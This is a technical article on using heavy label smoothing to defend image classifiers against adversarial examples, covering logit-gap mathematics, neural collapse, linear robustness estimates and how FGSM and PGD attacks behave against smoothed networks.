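# Heavy label smoothing as a defence against adversarial examples, and its cost in clean accuracy

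## Smoothed labels and adversarial examples: the background

Label smoothing is a small change to the training of neural network classifiers. In ordinary training, the label for a photograph of a cat puts probability 1 on "cat" and 0 on every other class. A smoothed label spreads some of that probability equally among the other classes. Mild smoothing has been common since the mid-2010s because it tends to make classifiers slightly more accurate on new data. In 2019 several groups used much heavier smoothing than usual and reported that the resulting networks also seemed to resist adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defined these as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that lead a network to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

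### From logits to the smoothed label

A classifier for ten classes produces ten numbers called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all ten. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 5 and the other nine are 0. Then e⁵ is about 148.4, e⁰ is 1, and the probability of "cat" is 148.4/157.4, or 0.943. Each other class gets about 0.006. Adding the same number to all ten logits does not change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The logit gap is the true class's logit minus a wrong class's logit, which is 5 in this example.

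Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy between the label q and the predicted probabilities p:

loss = −Σ q(k) ln p(k), summed over the K classes.

An ordinary label is "one-hot": 1 for the true class, 0 elsewhere. Every term but one drops out, and the loss for the cat picture is −ln 0.943, or about 0.059. If the gap grows from 5 to 10, the loss falls to about 0.0004. It reaches zero at no finite gap, so training keeps pushing the gap wider. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), saw two dangers in this. The network may overfit its training examples, and it may become so confident that it adapts poorly as training goes on. Their remedy was to mix the one-hot label with the uniform distribution:

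label = (1 − α) × one-hot + α/K.

The number α is the smoothing factor. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the true class gets 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each wrong class gets 0.01. With α = 0.9, the true class gets 0.19, still roughly twice the 0.09 that each wrong class gets.

Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a smoothed label is the average result of keeping the correct label with probability 1 − α and otherwise drawing one at random from all K classes. At α = 0.9, nine in ten labels would be drawn at random and correct only by chance.

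The loss splits in the same proportions, into (1 − α) times the cross-entropy with the one-hot label plus α times the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution. At α = 0.1 the one-hot part has nine times the weight of the uniform part, and at α = 0.9 the weights are reversed. A wide gap now gives a high loss. For the cat picture with α = 0.9, the loss is about 4.1 at a gap of 5 and about 8.1 at a gap of 10.

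### One label, several conventions

Papers differ in how they state the amount of smoothing, and the difference matters most at extreme settings. Szegedy and colleagues called the smoothing factor ε, which papers on attacks use for the size of a perturbation. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) and *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) use the same formula but call the factor α.

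Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, used a different formula. They moved a mass s from the true class to the wrong classes only, leaving 1 − s for the true class and s/(K − 1) for each of the others. The original formula spreads α evenly over all K classes, so the true class gets α/K back and s = α(K − 1)/K. With ten classes, s = 0.9α, and s = 0.9 gives the uniform label. Summers and Dinneen capped s at 1 − 1/K because the uniform label carries no information about the image. Their s = 0.75 corresponds to α = 0.83.

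Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, also spread the mass over only the wrong classes, but they call this mass α and allow values up to 1. At α = 1, with ten classes, the true class would get nothing and each wrong class would get one ninth. In *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* (2019), α is the weight that stays on the one-hot label and β is the smoothing, so an α of 0.1 there corresponds to an α of 0.9 in the original formula.

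| α (share replaced by the uniform distribution) | True class | Each wrong class | s (mass on wrong classes only) | Weight kept on the one-hot label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

*The same ten-class label under each convention.*

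From here on, α has the meaning given in the first column, and values from papers that use a different convention are converted to match.

### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies what the attacker knows and how much they may change the image. Most work on heavy smoothing assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. The attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a perturbation budget ε (an ℓ∞ bound). The attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class.

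Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. The usual budget there is 8/255, meaning that the attacker may shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, Shafahi and colleagues allowed a much larger change, 0.3 of the full brightness range. Summers and Dinneen noted that a tight bound is convenient because researchers can assume that the altered image still shows the same thing, so nobody has to relabel it by hand.

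The simplest attack in this setting is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

For a linear model, an attack loses nothing by using only the sign of the gradient and discarding its size. As shown in lecture notes from MIT, if a model's score is a weighted sum of the pixels and each pixel can change by at most ε, the largest shift in the score comes from moving each pixel by ε according to the sign of its weight. That shift equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such pixel values, so many tiny changes add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, despite their many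 layers, behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. The attacker picks a starting point within the budget, takes a small signed step, clips any pixel that has moved outside the budget, then computes a new gradient and repeats. A common setting, which Fu and colleagues used, is 20 steps of ε/10 each. A pixel can then move 2ε in total, enough to cross the whole permitted range. Summers and Dinneen report that the first multi-step version of FGSM started from the unmodified image, and that Aleksander Madry and colleagues later changed this to a random starting point. They call the random start critical because a network trained against an attack that always starts from the image itself can easily become robust only at the training points.

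Attackers usually maximise cross-entropy. The main alternative is the margin loss, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. For the cat picture above, it is 0 − 5 = −5, and it becomes positive when the network misclassifies the image. The attacker can also repeat the whole procedure from other random starting points, called random restarts, and keep the most damaging run. An image then counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after every run. One of the attacks that Fu and colleagues tried made 20 runs, but it calculated its starting points instead of drawing them at random.

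### Adversarial training and how to read a robustness figure

Adversarial training is the standard defence, and nearly every paper on smoothing uses it as a comparison. The engineer generates adversarial examples against the network during training and trains it on them with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used a weighted sum of the losses on the original image and its FGSM version. According to *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), this cut a network's error rate on adversarial MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, FGSM takes little computation, and Shafahi and colleagues cite evidence that a simple two-stage attack breaks networks hardened with FGSM alone.

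The form of adversarial training in general use today comes from Madry and colleagues. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, write it as a minimum over a maximum. Training finds the perturbation within the budget that most raises the loss on each image, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed image. The inner search is normally PGD, and it is slow because it has to start afresh for every batch after the weights change. Summers and Dinneen count N + 1 forward and backward passes through the network for an attack of N steps, compared with one for ordinary training, and N is typically between 5 and 20. Shafahi and colleagues put the total at 10 to 100 times the computation of standard training. Changing the labels adds practically no computation, which explains much of the interest in smoothing as a substitute.

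Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Fu and colleagues trained a large image network (a WideResNet-34-10) on CIFAR-10 and reached a clean accuracy of 95.44% with normal training and 86.83% with Madry's adversarial training. Lee and colleagues report 87.19% for their own adversarially trained baseline.

In return for the lost accuracy, the network gains robust accuracy, which is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under a named attack. The figure must be reported with the attack's name because stronger attacks lower it. The same adversarially trained network of Fu and colleagues kept 56.88% under FGSM, 51.24% under 20-step PGD and 49.13% under the attack with 20 starting points, as the search improved. Robust accuracy is thus an upper bound on true robustness, since an attack that fails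 on an image may have missed an adversarial version within the budget.

Some papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. For this network and 20-step PGD, it is (86.83 − 51.24)/86.83, or about 41%. This rate excludes images that the network misclassifies before the attack, so a network with poor clean accuracy can look better on this measure than on robust accuracy.

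The adversarially trained network lost fewer than eight points between the weakest and the strongest of these three attacks. A much larger drop is the usual sign of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist within the budget but the defence's gradients don't lead the attack to them. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* describes the basic case, where a defence flattens the network's output around the training images until the gradients there are close to zero and the attacker can't tell which way to go. The attacker can still look for the nearby adversarial examples with another network's gradients. Researchers now also use "gradient masking" for gradients that are large enough to follow but lead the wrong way.

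### From regulariser to defence

Szegedy and colleagues did not have adversarial examples in mind when they proposed label smoothing. They used α = 0.1 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and gained about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Despite this small gain, the method spread quickly. *Learning with Retrospection* (2020) says that many later image classifiers adopted it, and that it also lowered the word error rate in speech recognition and raised the standard quality score in machine translation.

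David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow proposed label smoothing as a defence in 2016, in a chapter of *Perturbations, Optimization, and Statistics*, edited by Hazan, Papandreou and Tarlow. They wanted a replacement for defensive distillation that needed less computation. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. According to Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), it had cut the success rate of then-current attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Label smoothing supplies soft targets without the first network.

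Early assessments of label smoothing were lukewarm. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* reported in the same year that it helped against FGSM but not against slower, more precise iterative attacks. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), reported that attackers could easily get round both smoothing and distillation with adversarial examples made on other networks. Summers and Dinneen write that one group found a little smoothing lowered robustness on ImageNet by about one percentage point.

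Earlier work used label smoothing as a side ingredient, mostly at mild settings. In 2019, researchers began testing it as the main defence. Shafahi and colleagues studied it as a possible "replacement for adversarial training", using "aggressive" smoothing, with α = 0.75 in their analysis of MNIST, and adding random noise to the training images. Summers and Dinneen used α = 0.83 on CIFAR-10 without noise. Both groups reported robust accuracy close to or above that of adversarial training. Goibert and Dohmatob tried other ways of distributing the probability mass and found gains against several attacks. A year later, Fu and colleagues settled on α = 0.9, the value at which their 20-step PGD attack was least successful.

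## Why heavy smoothing gathers the logits into a narrow range

Smoothed labels stop training from widening the gap between the true class's logit and the others without limit, because the loss rises again once the gap passes a certain size. That size depends only on the smoothing factor α and the number of classes K. At α = 0.9 with ten classes, a network that fits its labels perfectly gives the true class a logit only 0.75 above the others.

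### The loss written in logit gaps

Let z(k) be the logit of class k, let t be the true class, and let M(i) = z(t) − z(i) be the gap between the true class and a wrong class i. Under softmax, ln p(k) equals z(k) minus the logarithm of the sum of all K exponentials. Putting this into the cross-entropy gives

loss = ln Σ e^z(j) − Σ q(k) z(k), with both sums over all K classes.

Each wrong class has a share α/K of the label and the true class has the remainder, so the last sum equals z(t) minus α/K times the sum of the gaps. Taking z(t) inside the logarithm leads to the form that Fu and colleagues use:

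loss = ln(1 + Σ e^−M(i)) + (α/K) Σ M(i), with both sums over the K − 1 wrong classes.

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy with a one-hot label, at full weight. It falls as the gaps widen, but by less and less. The second term is a penalty that rises linearly with each gap. For the cat picture, with nine gaps of 5 and α = 0.9, the first term is 0.059 and the penalty is 0.09 × 45 = 4.05. They add up to the loss of about 4.1 given earlier. Goibert and Dohmatob prove that training with any other soft label is also equivalent to one-hot training plus a penalty on the logits, though that penalty weights the classes differently.

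### The gap at which the two terms balance

Training stops changing a gap when the derivative of the loss with respect to it is zero. For wrong class i the derivative is

α/K − e^−M(i) / (1 + Σ e^−M(j)),

and the fraction is simply p(i), the probability that the network gives to that class. With one-hot labels α is zero and the derivative, −p(i), never quite reaches zero. With smoothed labels, training widens the gap while p(i) is above α/K and narrows it once p(i) has fallen below. The balance comes when every wrong class has a probability of exactly α/K. All the gaps are then equal, and their common value m satisfies 1/(e^m + K − 1) = α/K, or

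m = ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α).

The loss is lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each wrong class's logit by the target gap, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the true class's share of the label to a wrong class's share. With ten classes and α = 0.9, the shares are 0.19 and 0.09, so the ratio is 2.11 and the target gap is 0.75. The gap is 4.51 at α = 0.1, 2.40 at α = 0.5 and 0.42 at α = 0.95. The loss is convex in the gaps, so it has no other minimum where training could settle.

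Heavy smoothing strongly discourages confident answers. With ten classes and α = 0.9, the loss is 2.303 when all ten logits are equal, 2.266 at the target gap, and 2.417 at a gap of 2. Any gap wider than about 1.4 gives a higher loss than no gap, so a network that is very confident in the right class has a higher loss than one that can't tell the classes apart.

The formula describes images that the network can fit. In *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at the ones it gets wrong. They write the penalty equivalently as α times the difference between the true class's logit and the average logit. If a wrong class outscores the true one, the true class's logit minus the wrong class's is negative, and widening that gap lowers the penalty. Zhou and colleagues call this "error amplification". They trained an image classifier (DeiT-Small) on ImageNet with only the part of the penalty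 that comes from these higher-scoring wrong classes, rescaled, and accuracy fell from 74.21% to 73.63%. The full penalty raised accuracy to 75.91%, and dropping the harmful part raised it only slightly further, to 75.98%.

"Amplification" is a little misleading as a description of the whole loss. The highest-scoring class has a probability of at least 1/K, which is more than α/K, so the derivative still has the sign that corrects the mistake, but smoothing weakens the correction. With ten classes and all logits equal, the push on each logit gap is 0.1 under one-hot labels and 0.01 at α = 0.9.

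### How large α must be depends on the number of classes

A smoothing factor of 0.9 is extreme for ten classes but much less so for a thousand. Spreading 0.9 of the label evenly over a thousand classes gives each wrong class 0.0009 and the true class 0.1009, which is 112 times as much, compared with about twice as much for ten classes.

| Number of classes | Target gap at α = 0.1 | at α = 0.5 | at α = 0.9 | at α = 0.95 | α that gives a gap of 0.75 |
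|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.94 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 4.51 | 2.40 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 6.80 | 4.62 | 2.49 | 1.83 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 9.11 | 6.91 | 4.72 | 3.98 | 0.9989 |

*Target gaps from the formula m = ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α).*

On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, α = 0.9 leaves a wider target gap than α = 0.1 does on CIFAR-10. Matching the narrow range that α = 0.9 produces on CIFAR-10 would take an α of about 0.989 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and about 0.9989 on ImageNet. Results at the same α therefore don't reflect the same strength of smoothing when the datasets have different numbers of classes.

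### Measured logits

The loss determines only the differences between logits. Their overall level is set by weight decay, the usual small penalty on large weights. In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) solved a simplified model of a network with weight decay and found that the logits for each image add up to zero. With ten classes, the true class therefore has a logit of 0.9m and each wrong class has a logit of −0.1m, where m is the gap between them. For α = 0.9, these values are 0.67 and −0.07.

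Fu and colleagues trained networks at different smoothing factors. At α = 0.9, the logits ranged from about −0.08 to 0.7.

| α | Predicted wrong-class logit | Predicted true-class logit | Range measured by Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value | no finite value | −5.00 to 15 |
| 0.1 | −0.45 | 4.06 | −0.55 to 4.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.32 | 2.87 | −0.40 to 3.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.24 | 2.16 | −0.30 to 2.2 |
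| 0.7 | −0.17 | 1.50 | −0.20 to 1.6 |
| 0.9 | −0.07 | 0.67 | −0.08 to 0.7 |

*Predictions for ten classes, from the target gap and logits that add up to zero, beside measured ranges.*

At all nine smoothing factors tested, from 0.1 to 0.9, the measured range is between 3% and 12% wider than the target gap. Some excess is expected, because the range includes the images furthest from the target on either side. Without smoothing, the formula has no finite value, and the measured range of 20 depends on when training stopped and how much weight decay limited the logits.

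Summers and Dinneen found much the same in a smaller network, an 18-layer ResNet. On unmodified CIFAR-10 test images, its logits covered a range of about 20 without smoothing and about 1.2 with α = 0.83. The target gap at this α is ln 3, or 1.10. The distribution of the logits they plotted for the smoothed network had two distinct peaks, as expected if every image has one logit near the upper value and nine near the lower one. They also observed, more informally, that this pattern appeared at every positive amount of smoothing and grew stronger as the smoothing increased.

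The two peaks matter because a narrow range alone would be a trivial change. Dividing all the logits of a finished network by 20 shrinks their range to a twentieth without changing any predictions. Smoothing also removes much of the variation from image to image and from one wrong class to another. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) stresses the contrast with one-hot labels, which only reward a large lead for the true class and let the wrong-class logits differ widely from one another. Smoothed labels draw the gap between the true-class logit and each wrong-class logit towards the same constant.

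### Clusters one layer down

The same pattern appears in the penultimate layer, the last layer before the logits. Its output for an image is a list of numbers, the image's features. The final layer holds a weight vector for each class, which Müller and colleagues call the class's template, and the logit is the features multiplied by the template and summed. The squared distance between features x and template w is

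|x − w|² = |x|² − 2 x·w + |w|².

The first term is the same for every class, and the last is usually about the same, so a higher logit means a shorter distance to the template. If the correct class's logit is higher than a wrong class's by m, the squared distance to the wrong template is 2m larger than the squared distance to the correct one. If all nine gaps are equal, the image's features lie close to their own template and equally far from the other nine.

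To visualize this, Müller and colleagues chose three classes at a time, found the plane through their three templates, and projected the features of 100 images per class onto it. For airplanes, automobiles and birds from CIFAR-10, a network trained without smoothing produced broad clusters. With α = 0.1, the clusters were tight and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy, 86.8% and 86.7%, so tighter clusters did not in themselves mean better classification. The triangle also appeared with a different network on CIFAR-100 and a third on ImageNet.

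Two very similar classes, toy poodles and miniature poodles, behaved differently. They remained hard to separate even on the training images, and with smoothing they lay along an arc at a constant distance from the third class, a fish called the tench. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) repeats these plots but places more emphasis on how the distance between similar classes increases as their clusters tighten.

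Equal spacing erases information about which classes resemble each other. An ordinary network's logits might show that one poodle looks slightly more like a tench than another does. Müller and colleagues estimated how much of this detail survives, using 600 training images of airplanes and dogs. They calculated mutual information, which here measures how precisely the difference between the "airplane" and "dog" logits identifies the individual image. Its maximum possible value was ln 600, or 6.4. It rose quickly at the start of training and then fell, especially with smoothing, to slightly above ln 2, or 0.69. At exactly ln 2, the logit difference would identify only the image's class.

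*Label Smoothing++* (2025) reports a similar pattern on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In its plots, the clusters are compact with smoothed labels and dispersed with one-hot labels. Such plots can distort distances, so the paper's measurements of the angles between cluster centres are better evidence. With smoothing, the centres were equally far apart, whereas one-hot training kept some classes closer together than others.

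*Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) offers an explanation at the level of single neurons. In networks trained on MNIST digits with some labels deliberately wrong, most neurons in the penultimate layer responded mainly to one digit. If each neuron responds mainly to one class, images of that class activate the same few neurons and end up close together. Label smoothing had a weaker version of the same effect.

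The clusters are tightest on the training images. In Müller and colleagues' CIFAR-100 plots, a class that formed a compact cluster on the training images spread towards the centre of the triangle on new images. The loss compares logits with the target only at the training images, so it does not directly control the logits at the slightly altered images that an attacker searches.

### What heavier smoothing changes beyond the scale

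Theorists have since connected these clusters with neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. The features of each class shrink towards their average, the class averages become equally distant from one another, and the templates line up with the averages. The collapse also happens with one-hot labels. Guo and colleagues trained networks for 800 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 and found that smoothing with α = 0.05 made the collapse happen sooner and go further.

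One explanation for part of the difference between one-hot and smoothed training is how each loss depends on the wrong classes' probabilities. If the network gives the nine wrong classes a total probability of 0.09, the one-hot loss is the same however that total is divided among them. The smoothed loss is lowest when each gets 0.01, so training with it evens out their probabilities.

The final arrangement of the classes may still be the same with one-hot and smoothed labels. *Are All Losses Created Equal* (2022) proves that neural collapse is the only optimal solution for both kinds of label in the "unconstrained feature model", a simplified model in which training can place the features anywhere instead of having to compute them from an image. In this model, smoothing changes how far apart the classes are but not their arrangement.

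The result depends on the network being able to shrink its features and templates. *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) fixes the lengths of both and scales the logits by a constant τ. For large enough τ, the best solution under smoothing is no longer neural collapse. This is probably because the fully spread-out arrangement would then make the gaps wider than the target, and with the lengths fixed, only changing the angles can narrow them.

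Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, find a similar split between shape and scale for two-class linear classifiers. Such a classifier has a single weight vector and usually can't give every image the same logit. Training finds a compromise, which they describe as two nearly separate tasks. The direction of the weight vector determines how tightly the logits cluster relative to their average, and its length then moves the average close to the target. They prove that for Gaussian (bell-shaped) data, the best direction is that of Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups.

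They tested this on artificial data, with a simple squared penalty on the logits in place of label smoothing. Adding a small penalty changed the direction abruptly. As the penalty grew further, the direction hardly moved, but the length kept changing. The plateau was flattest when the noise was close to Gaussian. A linear classifier's decision boundary depends only on the direction, so raising α from moderate to heavy would narrow the logits further but barely change the boundary or any image's distance from it.

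Deep networks are not linear, so heavy smoothing may change more in them than the scale. Guo and colleagues varied α from 0 to nearly 1 and found that the average length of the features and templates fell steadily as α rose. Neural collapse was strongest at intermediate values and weaker at both ends. Their measure of collapse compares the spread within classes with the distance between classes, so it can worsen at high α simply because the classes have moved closer together. Collapse and test error both changed little between 0.02 and 0.8. Fu and colleagues chose 0.9, which is above that range.

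### As α approaches 1

When α is close to 1, the target gap is roughly K(1 − α), so it shrinks to zero in proportion to the weight left on the one-hot label. With ten classes, the gap is 0.096 at α = 0.99. At α = 1, the label is uniform and no longer identifies the class.

As α rises, the reduction in loss from separating the logits shrinks even faster than the target gap. A network that gives ten equal logits has a loss of 2.303 at any α. Reaching the target gap lowers that loss by 1.80 at α = 0.1, by 0.037 at α = 0.9 and by 0.010 at α = 0.95.

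Weight decay competes with this small gain. In the solution of Guo and colleagues, it has the same effect on the gap as a larger smoothing factor. The gap is

ln(1 + K(1 − α′)/α′), where α′ = α + λ√(KN).

Here N is the number of training images and λ is the strength of the penalty on the features and the final weights. If the added term is 0.05, the gap falls by a tenth at α = 0.1, from 4.51 to 4.05, and by more than two fifths at α = 0.9, from 0.75 to 0.42. Once α′ reaches 1, the best solution sets every logit to zero, so training can fail completely even though the label still gives the true class slightly more weight than the others.

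Guo and colleagues saw test error rise rapidly under very heavy smoothing. They explain that nearly uniform labels no longer provide a useful training signal, and that noise dominates the classifier as the features and templates shrink towards zero. They also think fairly large values of α can work on datasets with more classes, such as CIFAR-100, which is consistent with the target gap growing with K.

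In the original formula, smoothing stops at the uniform label, where α = 1. Goibert and Dohmatob's convention also allows labels that give the true class less mass than each wrong class. If 0.95 of the mass is split evenly among the nine wrong classes, each gets 0.106 and the true class gets 0.05. The target logit gap is then −0.75, and a network that fits such labels gives the true class its lowest logit.

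## How narrow logits change the gradients an attack follows

Heavy smoothing cuts the true class's logit lead to less than 1. A smaller lead does not necessarily make a network easier to fool, because that depends on how large the lead is compared with how fast it shrinks when the pixels change. Shafahi and colleagues used this comparison to estimate the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction.

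### Logit gap divided by gradient gap

The estimate treats each logit as a linear function of the pixels near the image. If ∇z(k) is the gradient of class k's logit with respect to the pixels, a small change δ alters that logit by about δ·∇z(k). A wrong class i overtakes the true class t when

z(t) + δ·∇z(t) < z(i) + δ·∇z(i).

The attacker closes the gap fastest by moving every pixel by the full budget ε, against the sign of the difference between the two gradients:

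δ = −ε · sign(∇z(t) − ∇z(i)).

This narrows the logit gap by ε times the gradient gap, which is the sum of the absolute values of that difference. Class i can therefore win once the budget exceeds

ε_L = (z(t) − z(i)) / ‖∇z(t) − ∇z(i)‖₁,

the logit gap divided by the gradient gap. The wrong class with the smallest ratio sets the limit for the image.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the logit gap is 5 and the gradient gap is 500. Then ε_L is 0.01, or about 2.6/255, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 succeeds easily. To withstand that budget, the network would need a gradient gap below 159. With a logit gap of 0.75, which is the target when α = 0.9, it would need a gradient gap below 24, or less than 0.008 on average for each of the 3,072 pixel values.

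A network can raise the ratio by widening the logit gap, by shrinking the gradients, or by making the gradients of the true and wrong classes point in similar directions, so that a change that lowers one logit also lowers the other. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training narrowed the logit gap on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the ratio rose because the gradient gap shrank much more. This led them to ask whether narrowing the logit gap directly, with smoothed labels, would also shrink the gradients.

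They checked the estimate by comparing the share of test images whose ε_L exceeded the budget with the accuracy they measured under attack.

| Network | Budget | Predicted accuracy | Measured, cross-entropy attack | Measured, margin-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
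| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |

*The linear estimate beside the accuracies measured by Shafahi and colleagues.*

The prediction for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is within about a point of the measurements. On MNIST, the estimate was almost 39 points too low for the adversarially trained network, so Shafahi and colleagues are generous in calling it a good ballpark figure there as well. A budget of 0.3 is probably too large for a straight-line approximation.

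Even the close match on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measured figures come from FGSM, a one-step attack that, like the estimate, uses only the gradient at the original image. Under 20-step PGD with cross-entropy, the same network's accuracy was 45.84%, nine points below the prediction. If the gradients grow as the attacker moves away from the image, both the estimate and FGSM will overstate the network's robustness.

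### Why the scale of the logits makes no difference

Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant c also multiplies the logit gap and the gradient gap by c, so their ratio stays the same. Even without the linear approximation, the rescaled network has exactly the same adversarial examples, because it predicts the same class for every image.

Dividing the logits by 17 would account for the narrower range that Summers and Dinneen measured with smoothing, but it would leave the network exactly as easy to fool. Smoothing makes the network harder to fool only if it shrinks the gradient gap by a larger factor than the logit gap.

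Goibert and Dohmatob missed this when they adapted the estimate, putting 1 in the numerator instead of the logit gap. As a result, any reduction in the gradients looks like robustness. By their formula, dividing all the logits by 20 would make a network 20 times harder to fool. They started by comparing probabilities, whose difference can't exceed 1, but put the gradients of the logits in the denominator.

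Shafahi and colleagues measured both gaps on MNIST with α = 0.75. Smoothing alone shrank the gradient gap, but it also shrank the logit gap, by enough that the estimated robustness (the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap) fell very slightly. The ratio improved markedly only when they also added random noise to the training images.

On MNIST, the linear estimate gives no reason to expect smoothing alone to help. But on CIFAR-10, PGD fails on most images against networks trained with heavy label smoothing. Either smoothing reduces the gradient gap by more than the logit gap on CIFAR-10, or the attack is moving in the wrong direction.

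### How large logits stopped attacks on distilled networks

Rescaling the logits can stop an attack from finding adversarial examples, though it can't change which ones exist. The best-known case is defensive distillation, which label smoothing was first meant to replace. Distillation divides the logits by a large constant, the temperature, before applying softmax during training, so the network learns large logits to compensate. Setting the temperature back to 1 after training makes the softmax inputs many times larger. Softmax then gives the winning class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero.

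*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) works through the same rounding problem in undefended networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. For one image of a filled bubble, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which made the wrong-class probability too small for the standard 32-bit format. The computed probabilities were exactly 1 and 0, the same as the label, so the gradient was zero. A similar image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1. Its wrong-class probability was only about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, but the gradient was not zero. A signed attack ignores the gradient's size, so it can use a tiny gradient but not one that is exactly zero.

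Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation by computing the attack's objective from the logits, without softmax. The margin loss is also computed from the logits. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant multiplies the gradient of this loss by the same constant and leaves every sign unchanged, so an attack that takes signed steps takes the same steps as on the original network. For one of the ballot networks, a ResNet-20, Mahmood and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 and 64.7% at 16/255 when the attack used cross-entropy. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so accuracy can rise only if the attack is failing. When the attack used a loss computed from the logits, accuracy was zero at both budgets.

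Heavily smoothed networks have small logits and assign substantial probabilities to the wrong classes, so the gradient of the cross-entropy does not vanish. Smoothing does change how the attack combines the wrong classes.

### An average over nine directions

The gradient that a cross-entropy attack follows is

∇loss = Σ p(i) [∇z(i) − ∇z(t)], summed over the wrong classes.

Each term is the direction that brings one wrong class closer to the true class, weighted by that class's probability. PGD keeps only the signs of the sum, so the relative sizes of the probabilities matter more than their absolute sizes. The attack moves toward one wrong class if that class has most of the wrong-class probability, and follows the unweighted average of the nine directions if all nine classes are equally probable.

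At α = 0.9 with ten classes, a network that fits its labels gives each wrong class a probability of 0.09. The wrong class with the nearest boundary therefore gets only a ninth of the total weight in the gradient. Relative to the "cat" logit, a pixel change that raises the "dog" logit may lower the logits of the other eight classes. If their combined effect is larger, the attacker moves that pixel in the opposite direction.

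These weights apply when the attacker uses the one-hot label, as Fu and colleagues did. With the smoothed label, each weight would be p(i) − α/K. This difference is zero where the network fits its labels exactly, so small errors in the fit would determine the direction of the attack.

Any positive α draws the nine wrong-class probabilities together, so their weights at the starting image are equal however much smoothing is used. The amount of smoothing matters later in the attack. Suppose the true class's logit falls and one wrong class's logit rises by the same amount until they meet, while the other eight stay fixed. Each of the two has then moved by half the target gap m, and the rising class's share of the wrong-class weight is e^(m/2) / (e^(m/2) + 8).

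| α | Target gap | Share at the starting image | Share at the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 6.79 | 11% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 4.51 | 11% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 11% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 11% | 15% |

*Weight of the nearest wrong class in the cross-entropy gradient, as a share of all nine, for a network that fits its labels.*

With light smoothing, the attack starts by following an average of the gradients across classes but soon concentrates on one class. Heavy smoothing keeps it close to that average all the way to the decision boundary.

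This would account for a result that Summers and Dinneen found curious. Smoothing with α = 0.011 raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%, but accuracy under PGD rose much more gradually as α increased. FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting image, where the weights are equal however small α is. PGD takes further steps, which can benefit when one class pulls ahead. They did not offer this explanation, and wrote that the effect of smoothing on the loss surface "eludes understanding".

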